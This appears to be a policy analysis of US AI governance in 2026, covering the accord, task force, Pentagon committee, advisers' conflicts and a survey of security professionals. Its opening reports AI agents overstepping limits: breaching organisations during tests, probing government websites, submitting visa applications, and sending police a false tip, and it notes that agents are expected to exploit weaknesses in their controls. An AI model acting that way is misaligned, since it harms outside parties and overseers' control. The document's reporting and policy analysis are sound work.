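On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April. It revealed another such incident in September. OpenAI then paused training of its latest models after reporting that its agents had probed American government websites.

The June framework could have caught only part of this problem. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it covers the hacking abilities of advanced models. A test of ability would have shown that these agents could break into a company, but not that they would do so without an instruction. The test would also have come too late, since the framework applies before a model's release and these agents did their damage even earlier, some of them during the kind of test that is supposed to make release safe.

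Biden's order would have done only slightly better. It would have required companies to tell the government about large training runs and how they protected them, but the protections its drafters cared about were against people breaking in.

Nobody had clear legal responsibility for finding out what went wrong. When an American airliner crashes, a federal board investigates under a statute, whether or not the airline agrees. Congress has created no such body for AI. The companies investigated themselves, and METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, studied the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's cooperation. The Associated Press points out that the largest developers can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them.

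The public authorities that looked into the companies used general powers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law and can demand documents, confirmed an inquiry into the main AI developers on September 30. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry into the breach, using the Senate's oversight powers. CAISSI, the only federal body created to test frontier models for safety, kept a low profile.

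On October 16, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. CAISSI helped to write them, although it had stopped publishing evaluations. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a new category in the guidance, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. The AI system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target as it would be in an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

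The agencies exclude cases in which an outsider tricked the agent with hidden instructions or planted a fault in the model. This keeps the category clear in principle, but investigators may need weeks to rule out an attacker. The agencies include near misses and harms unrelated to hacking, such as unauthorised payments or messages to outsiders. Including such harms matters because an AI agent recently sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing.

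The practices include advance risk assessments, drills and outside audits. The agencies tell companies to expect AI agents to often find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them. Apollo Research and CNAS recommend control evaluations for a similar reason.

Australian researchers had already included such dangers in a security assessment before the attacks. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes a survey of 64 experts based on the British government's method for ranking national risks. The five threats included an agent that exceeds its authority and a laboratory that loses control of a model. The experts estimated a 10–20% chance that loss of control would cause at least moderate harm within five years. Moderate harm meant more than nine deaths or $20 million in losses, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.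 The survey shows that a security assessment can cover accidents that involve no enemy.

### The White House accord

Trump's next measure covered accidents but left them to the companies. On September 29 he and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord, formally a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised four layers of protection:

- Internal controls would monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from gaining access to systems by hacking or by accident.
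- An internal team would check that the controls worked and fix any faults.
- An independent external auditor would examine the company's safety measures.
- An independent committee of the company's board would review compliance.

The first layer directly addresses the summer's incidents and applies during training, when most of the trouble occurred. The promises include nothing comparable on discrimination or privacy.

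The accord has no legal force, but Arnold & Porter suggest it could still shape what courts and customers regard as reasonable conduct, even by companies that did not sign. That influence would probably take years to develop and might depend on more precise wording than fits on one page.

Officials met the signatories again on December 3, and the companies agreed to deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they would form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls and a first board review to follow by January 31, 2027. Part of the stated purpose is to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so alignment is now an official concern of the White House, even though the institutes have dropped "safety" from their names.

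The dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but they don't determine what an auditor must examine, whether anyone will publish the findings or what follows from a bad report. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if companies evaluate themselves and hire their own outside evaluators. CAISSI could audit the auditors, but with $10 million a year it would struggle to do this for six of the world's richest companies.

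### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in the technology industry (AFP, *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar*, 2026). He had already called AI a "national security issue" and rejected a pause (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026).

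His three deputies run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research, so the force is not purely a security body, although none of its four leaders is from NIST. It adopted its charter at its first meeting, on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to report to the president.

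The task force set up three committees that day, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Andrew Ferguson of the trade commission leads the committee on law enforcement and responsibility, Scott Kupor, the personnel director, leads the one on critical infrastructure, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon leads the one on reporting and response. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". It discussed no new laws or rules. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* adds that it promised to consult consumer groups and civil liberties advocates.

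The Super Intelligence Force's first case was again an accident that involved no enemy. A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That week the force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

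They had few means of enforcing the warning. Clayton said that the trade commission or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing, but both would have to rely on existing law, under which failing to report an AI accident promptly may not be an offence. One question in the charter is whether companies should have a legal duty to notify the government of breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a duty would probably need an act of Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has complained that Congress has not authorised the force.

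Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton might also let the industry create its own regulator. Stockbrokers have a regulator of this kind, which Clayton knows from his years as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. It works because the law makes most brokers join and lets the commission overrule it. An AI regulator without such a law could set standards, but companies that disliked them could leave.

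Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael as leaders frames model safety as a security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. The charter's requirement that the final report cover civil liberties partly addresses his objection. However, the report must also cover the dangers of excessive regulation, and the Labor Department handles effects on jobs.

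Michael will design the system through which companies warn the government about breaches, jailbreaks and other failures. In March he wrote the memorandum that supported blacklisting Anthropic, and the Pentagon is still defending the blacklisting in court. Accident reporting works best when companies expect officials to use their reports to prevent further accidents. Anthropic's lawyers have reason to wonder whether officials could instead use its reports in the next case against it.

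## How far advisers shape policy, and what they believe

Officials such as Michael hear from research centres, companies, campaigners and former colleagues, and they rarely say publicly whose advice they followed. Tracing an adviser's influence therefore means comparing the advice with what officials later did, then considering what else could explain a match. The best-documented case is the AGI preparation committee that Congress told the Pentagon to form.

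### From a Senate hearing to section 1535

In March 2025 Jim Mitre presented RAND's five problems to the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee, chaired by Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican. The other witnesses came from Scale AI and Cohere, both of which sell AI to governments. The Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *To Receive Testimony on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), records only two senators as present: Rounds and the senior Democrat, Jacky Rosen.

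Rounds told Mitre that the United States could not slow down without falling behind, and asked how it could keep the dangers in mind. Mitre agreed about staying ahead and mostly advised preparation. When Rosen asked about guardrails, Mitre recommended testing each new model's abilities in areas such as cyber attack and bioweapon design, but left the question of regulation to the government. In his written testimony he offered the five problems as a way to judge the next National Defense Strategy, but did not propose a committee.

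Rounds introduced a bill to create one on July 31. House and Senate negotiators unveiled a revised version on December 7, as DefenseScoop reported, and it became section 1535 of the 2026 defence act. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which is Rounds's bill, differs from the enacted text in several ways:

| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
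| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks" | None |
| Subject | AGI | AI more advanced than any existing system, including AGI |
| First duty | Analyse progress towards AGI | Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing such AI and reducing its risks |
| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical, to keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical" |
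| Human override | Not mentioned | Assess whether people could override AI |
| Money | Consider purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Estimate broad needs for funding, staff and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No schedule | At least once every three months |

The two texts have the same co-chairs, reporting deadline and expiry date, and almost the same list of members, so Rounds's bill was clearly a main source for the law. But while Rounds had asked for a strategy for adopting AGI, Congress called in section 1535 for the "risk-informed adoption, governance, and oversight" of advanced AI in general.

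The evidence that RAND influenced the law is circumstantial. Mitre and Rounds both wanted officials to watch foreign progress and avoid surprises. But Rounds had helped lead the Senate's work on AI since 2023, and the US-China commission had urged Congress to fund a race to AGI four months before the hearing. In his opening statement, Rounds cited the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a model as a warning. The clause on human override, which is the closest to RAND's concern about loss of control, was missing from his bill. Somebody added it later, and the public record does not show who.

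Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president, Brad Carson, is a former congressman and Pentagon official, says it "helped shape both House and Senate versions" of the committee. It says the final text combines section 1626 of the Senate's defence bill with section 235 of the House's. It also says it lobbied directly for the AI security framework in section 1513 and helped keep the assessment framework in section 1533 during the final negotiations. These claims are plausible, because congressional staff often take suggestions from such groups. But the group doesn't identify any wording it supplied, and it has an interest in impressing its supporters.

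### Has the committee met?

The Pentagon had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that it had done so or that the committee had met. The act does not require an announcement, so the Pentagon may have complied without saying so publicly.

On March 3 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth to have his department brief Senate staff within 60 days. In his letter, included in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he presents the committee as important for competition with China. According to Axios (2026), he also wrote that many experts expect AI to soon match or surpass people at tasks including "AI research and development itself". Hendrycks and colleagues had built their deterrence strategy around that possibility a year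 earlier, although Banks could have got the idea from many other people.

If the committee meets only as often as the act requires, it will meet three or four times before it reports. It has no staff or budget of its own, and its members are senior officials and officers with other full-time jobs. Basumallik and colleagues fear that members will send subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies Congress and postpone the harder disagreements. The act reserves no seats for outside scientists or research centres, so their influence will probably depend on whom those subordinates consult.

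The deputy secretary must send the report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Under the text in AGORA, it must give the committee's findings on six subjects:

- a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, and for reducing its risks
- the technologies that could lead to AGI, such as AI agents, new chip designs and computers modelled on the brain
- how adversaries might use AI, and whether they are pursuing AGI
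- how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks would affect future commanders
- a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with guardrails, an assessment of human override, resource needs and measurable goals
- the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, and ways to counter it

He must also publish the unclassified part, though he may add a classified annex. The policy concerns systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, but the act does not say whether "existing" refers to December 2025 or to the date of the report. This gives the writers room to avoid difficult questions, because if it means the date of the report, the policy would not have to cover models released in 2026, including those that broke into other organisations' computers.

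The committee will expire at the end of 2027, and the act requires nothing of it in its last 11 months except regular meetings. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) posted a proposed amendment that would give the Pentagon's AI office a continuing duty to prepare for AGI.

The president may give more attention to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report to him soon after the committee's deadline. Michael sits on both bodies. Hindustan Times reports that Hegseth also belongs to the task force, and that former AI czar David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are external participants.

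### Principles, an executive order and an action plan

The Defense Innovation Board's influence on the Pentagon's AI principles is much easier to establish, because the department said publicly that it was acting on the board's advice. The board proposed five principles in October 2019, and Secretary Mark Esper adopted them the following February:

- **Responsible:** people exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for what AI does.
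- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps against unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand the technology, and its methods and data are open to audit.
- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers check its safety and effectiveness within them.
- **Governable:** people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Esper's version was slightly weaker. The board wanted the department to "avoid" unintended bias, and he changed this to "minimize". The board had also singled out "escalatory" behaviour as a reason to shut a system down, and he left that word out.

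The principles have had less visible effect on what the Pentagon does. Its leaders left them out of the January 2026 strategy, a month after Congress told the department to assess models against them. Reliability would be the hardest principle for a frontier model to meet, because a general-purpose assistant in a headquarters has no short list of well-defined uses.

RAND's role in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI has been more controversial. In December 2023 *Politico* reported that RAND staff had helped to draft the order, including its reporting requirements for companies that train very large models, and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy. Critics suspected that donors worried about distant catastrophes had bought influence over the government's priorities. RAND confirmed that its staff had helped and said that its purpose was to share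 research with policymakers.

RAND therefore contributed to the text, but it is harder to say how different the order would have been without it. Officials were already pursuing similar measures. In July 2023, leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their models and share information about risks. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology and security in Biden's White House, so officials would probably have listened to RAND even without the grants. Much of the order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and work, which were not the main concerns of the funders whom RAND's critics suspected of influencing it. President Trump revoked the order after 15 months, so whatever influence RAND had over the reporting duties did not last.

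Gladstone AI had a government contract and plenty of press coverage, but its main proposals failed:

| Gladstone's proposal in 2024 | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| A ceiling on the computation used to train a model | Never adopted one |
| An agency whose permission developers would need | Created no such agency; Trump ended even compulsory reporting |
| Tighter export controls on chips | Tightened them under Biden, then allowed some sales to China under Trump |
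| More money for alignment research | Told agencies in 2026 to prioritise research on steerable and controllable AI |
| Possible criminal penalties for publishing powerful models' weights | Encouraged open-weight models in its 2025 AI Action Plan |

Even the partial matches are weak evidence that Gladstone influenced policy. Biden introduced his first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, before Gladstone had done its research, and many other people had called for work on alignment.

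### Conflicts of interest

Advisers on AI often have financial or professional ties to someone who could gain from their advice. At the Senate hearing, for example, Dan Tadross of Scale AI urged the Pentagon to adopt an "implementation-first" mindset and aim for wide use of AI agents within five years. He also told the senators that Scale was already working on such a system for two military commands. Tadross had helped set up the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center as a marine, and David Ferris, the witness from Cohere, had spent two years on the US Joint Staff before joining the company. Their experience gave them useful knowledge, but both worked for companies that stood to win business if the Pentagon took their advice.

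Investments are harder for the public to see. Eric Schmidt was still chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence when Anthropic named him among its investors in May 2021, two months after the commission called for much more federal spending on AI. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. His spokesperson said he had followed all the rules. That may be true, but the rules did not require him to tell the public what he owned.

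David Sacks raises a similar question. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* describes him as a venture capitalist who served as AI czar while a special government employee, a temporary status that lets people keep outside work. To judge whether he profited from his advice, the public would need to know which companies he had a stake in and which decisions affected them, because his profession alone does not show that he did.

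Philanthropic money creates a different kind of conflict, because donors usually want a policy rather than a profit. But a donor can also have a financial interest. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, invested in Anthropic in the same round as Schmidt. Matheny was also one of the first trustees of the body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, and he held that post while RAND staff were working on an order that would regulate the company. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Matheny resigned in December 2023, which Anthropic said was to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work.

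RAND says it manages conflicts of interest by training staff, screening projects and requiring disclosure, and that it publishes the source of funding for its research. Readers can then see who paid for a paper, but disclosure is less help in dealing with donors' influence over which questions get studied. A donor who does not influence a paper's conclusions can still shape the research by paying for ten researchers to work on loss of control and none to work on biased targeting software.

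In Britain, Faculty works for defence clients as well as the AI Security Institute. *The Guardian* reported in January 2025 that the company had experience of putting AI models on drones. Faculty said it had strict ethics policies and followed the Ministry of Defence's principles. An evaluator who has built military systems may know better where they fail, and having defence clients does not make Faculty's tests unsound. But the company could lose defence business if it became known for harsh findings about the kinds of models those clients want to use. The institute could reduce the risk of this influencing Faculty's findings by having a second organisation repeat the most important tests.

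In general, advisers can fairly reply that few people know enough to do the work. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Mitre says that technologists are "a little out of their depth" on national security, while many security officials "aren't up to speed" on where AI may be going. A government that refused advice from anyone with ties to AI companies or safety donors would lose much of the available expertise.

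That is a reason to use conflicted advisers but also to check their work, which military secrecy makes difficult. The Brennan Center complains that the use of AI in warfare has had "minimal transparency", so outsiders lack even basic information about what the Pentagon is adopting and whether it is effective and safe. Anyone can compare RAND's published arguments with its list of donors, but few people can compare a contractor's private advice with the system it later sells.

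### What 111 security professionals said

Most of what the public knows about advisers' beliefs comes from the few who write papers or testify. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues tried to reach a wider group in *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They invited 350 people through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and offered each $150. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 111 answered, 16 of them in interviews. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes.

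Most respondents (87%) were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Fewer than half of those had worked in the Pentagon, and more people gave their field as technology or technology policy (55%) than as defence and weapons (35%). The group therefore resembles Washington's AI policy community more than the officer corps.

Their median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032. Some objected to the question, and one wrote that AGI was not a useful idea for making policy.

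The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but people disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 15% to 75%. Some of the disagreement may come from the question, because one person could have imagined a single agent escaping from a test and another a permanent loss of control over AI in general. Those who read it the first way might now say it has already happened, but the researchers stopped collecting answers the day before Hugging Face disclosed the July attack.

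Respondents worried more about adversaries misusing AI than about loss of control. When they ranked threats to national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three, compared with 39% for people gradually ceding agency to AI. Most put the probability of a catastrophe that would kill more than 10 million people before 2050 below 10%, but 26% put it at 10% or more.

59% of respondents named the speed of response as one of the main gaps in American defences against AI threats, and 48% named laws and regulations. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. None of the 42 people who answered the optional section on cyber security was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits, and nearly half said this would depend entirely on how engineers had built the system. In written answers, respondents complained that the government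 lacked the expertise to check companies' claims, and some feared that companies would take advantage of this to shape policy for profit.

Almost all the respondents (96%) said people should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said AI should not autonomously control the systems that warn of an attack and carry launch orders. They were more divided on whether to use AI in those systems at all. Of the 42 who answered the nuclear section, half thought the risks outweighed the benefits, 21% were positive and the rest were neutral or undecided. They worried most that AI would make mistaken recommendations and that officers under pressure would trust them too readily.

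The most publicised result is that 61% put the likelihood of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at or above the risk they thought society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. But only 56 people gave a figure for both, so the 61% represents about 34 people, fewer than a third of the whole group. Nine of the 34 put the risk in the same range as their limit, not above it. In the foreword, retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, wrongly attribute the view to "a majority of respondents".

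A larger weakness of the sample is that people who already worry about AI are more likely to be in the researchers' networks and to spend 40 minutes on such a survey. The researchers acknowledge this and do not claim the group is representative. Many respondents also had little practice at forecasting. Seventeen gave dates in an impossible order, such as a later year for a 10% chance of AGI than for a 50% chance, and the researchers discarded their early and late estimates.

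The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey as a partner, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, wants AGI to be illegal without quantitative safety bounds. He has also urged AI companies to calculate the risk of losing control, much as Arthur Compton calculated the risk of the first atomic test. Shanahan and Reiner say they set out to find a similar number. The think tank says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. The partnership probably affected which questions the researchers asked more than how people answered them. A sponsor that sells AI to the Pentagon might have asked more about the drawbacks of delay.

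For these reasons, the percentages are a poor guide to what American security professionals as a whole think. They do show that at least some people with long careers in government, and not only AI companies and campaigners, are concerned about losing control of AI.

### How their answers compare with official policy

| Subject | Respondents | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% say only people should make it | Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should make it |
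| Autonomous weapons | 56% would ban lethal autonomy without human authorisation | The Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons after senior review |
| Mass surveillance with AI | 52% would ban it | The Pentagon wants "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts |
| Speed or safety | 32% lean towards safety, 29% towards speed, and 38% want a balance | The January strategy puts speed first |
| Arms control for weapons that use AI | 61% are in favour | The White House warned the UN against new international structures that could constrain innovation |

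On nuclear weapons, professional opinion and policy are close. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on AI in launch decisions, but left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. Her rule would have been stricter, because a person can make the final decision and still rely on a target list that AI has written.

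The disagreement over autonomous weapons may be smaller than it looks. Under the directive, a commander authorises the use of the weapon but need not approve each strike. Some respondents might accept this as human authorisation, while others would insist on a human decision for every target.

Pentagon leaders and the respondents differ most clearly over speed. Hegseth told officials to accept the risks of imperfect alignment, and in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* his AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says of the American technology industry, "It's going to stay ahead." Only 2% of the respondents strongly favoured speed over safety. But few strongly favoured safety over speed either, and some complained in written answers that leaders dwelt too much on risk.

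Officials and respondents agree most about independent testing, at least in what they say. Respondents rated testing and evaluation the most effective protection against catastrophe. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, as saying the government will not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". When he spoke in October, the federal centre for testing frontier models was still small and had no permanent director.
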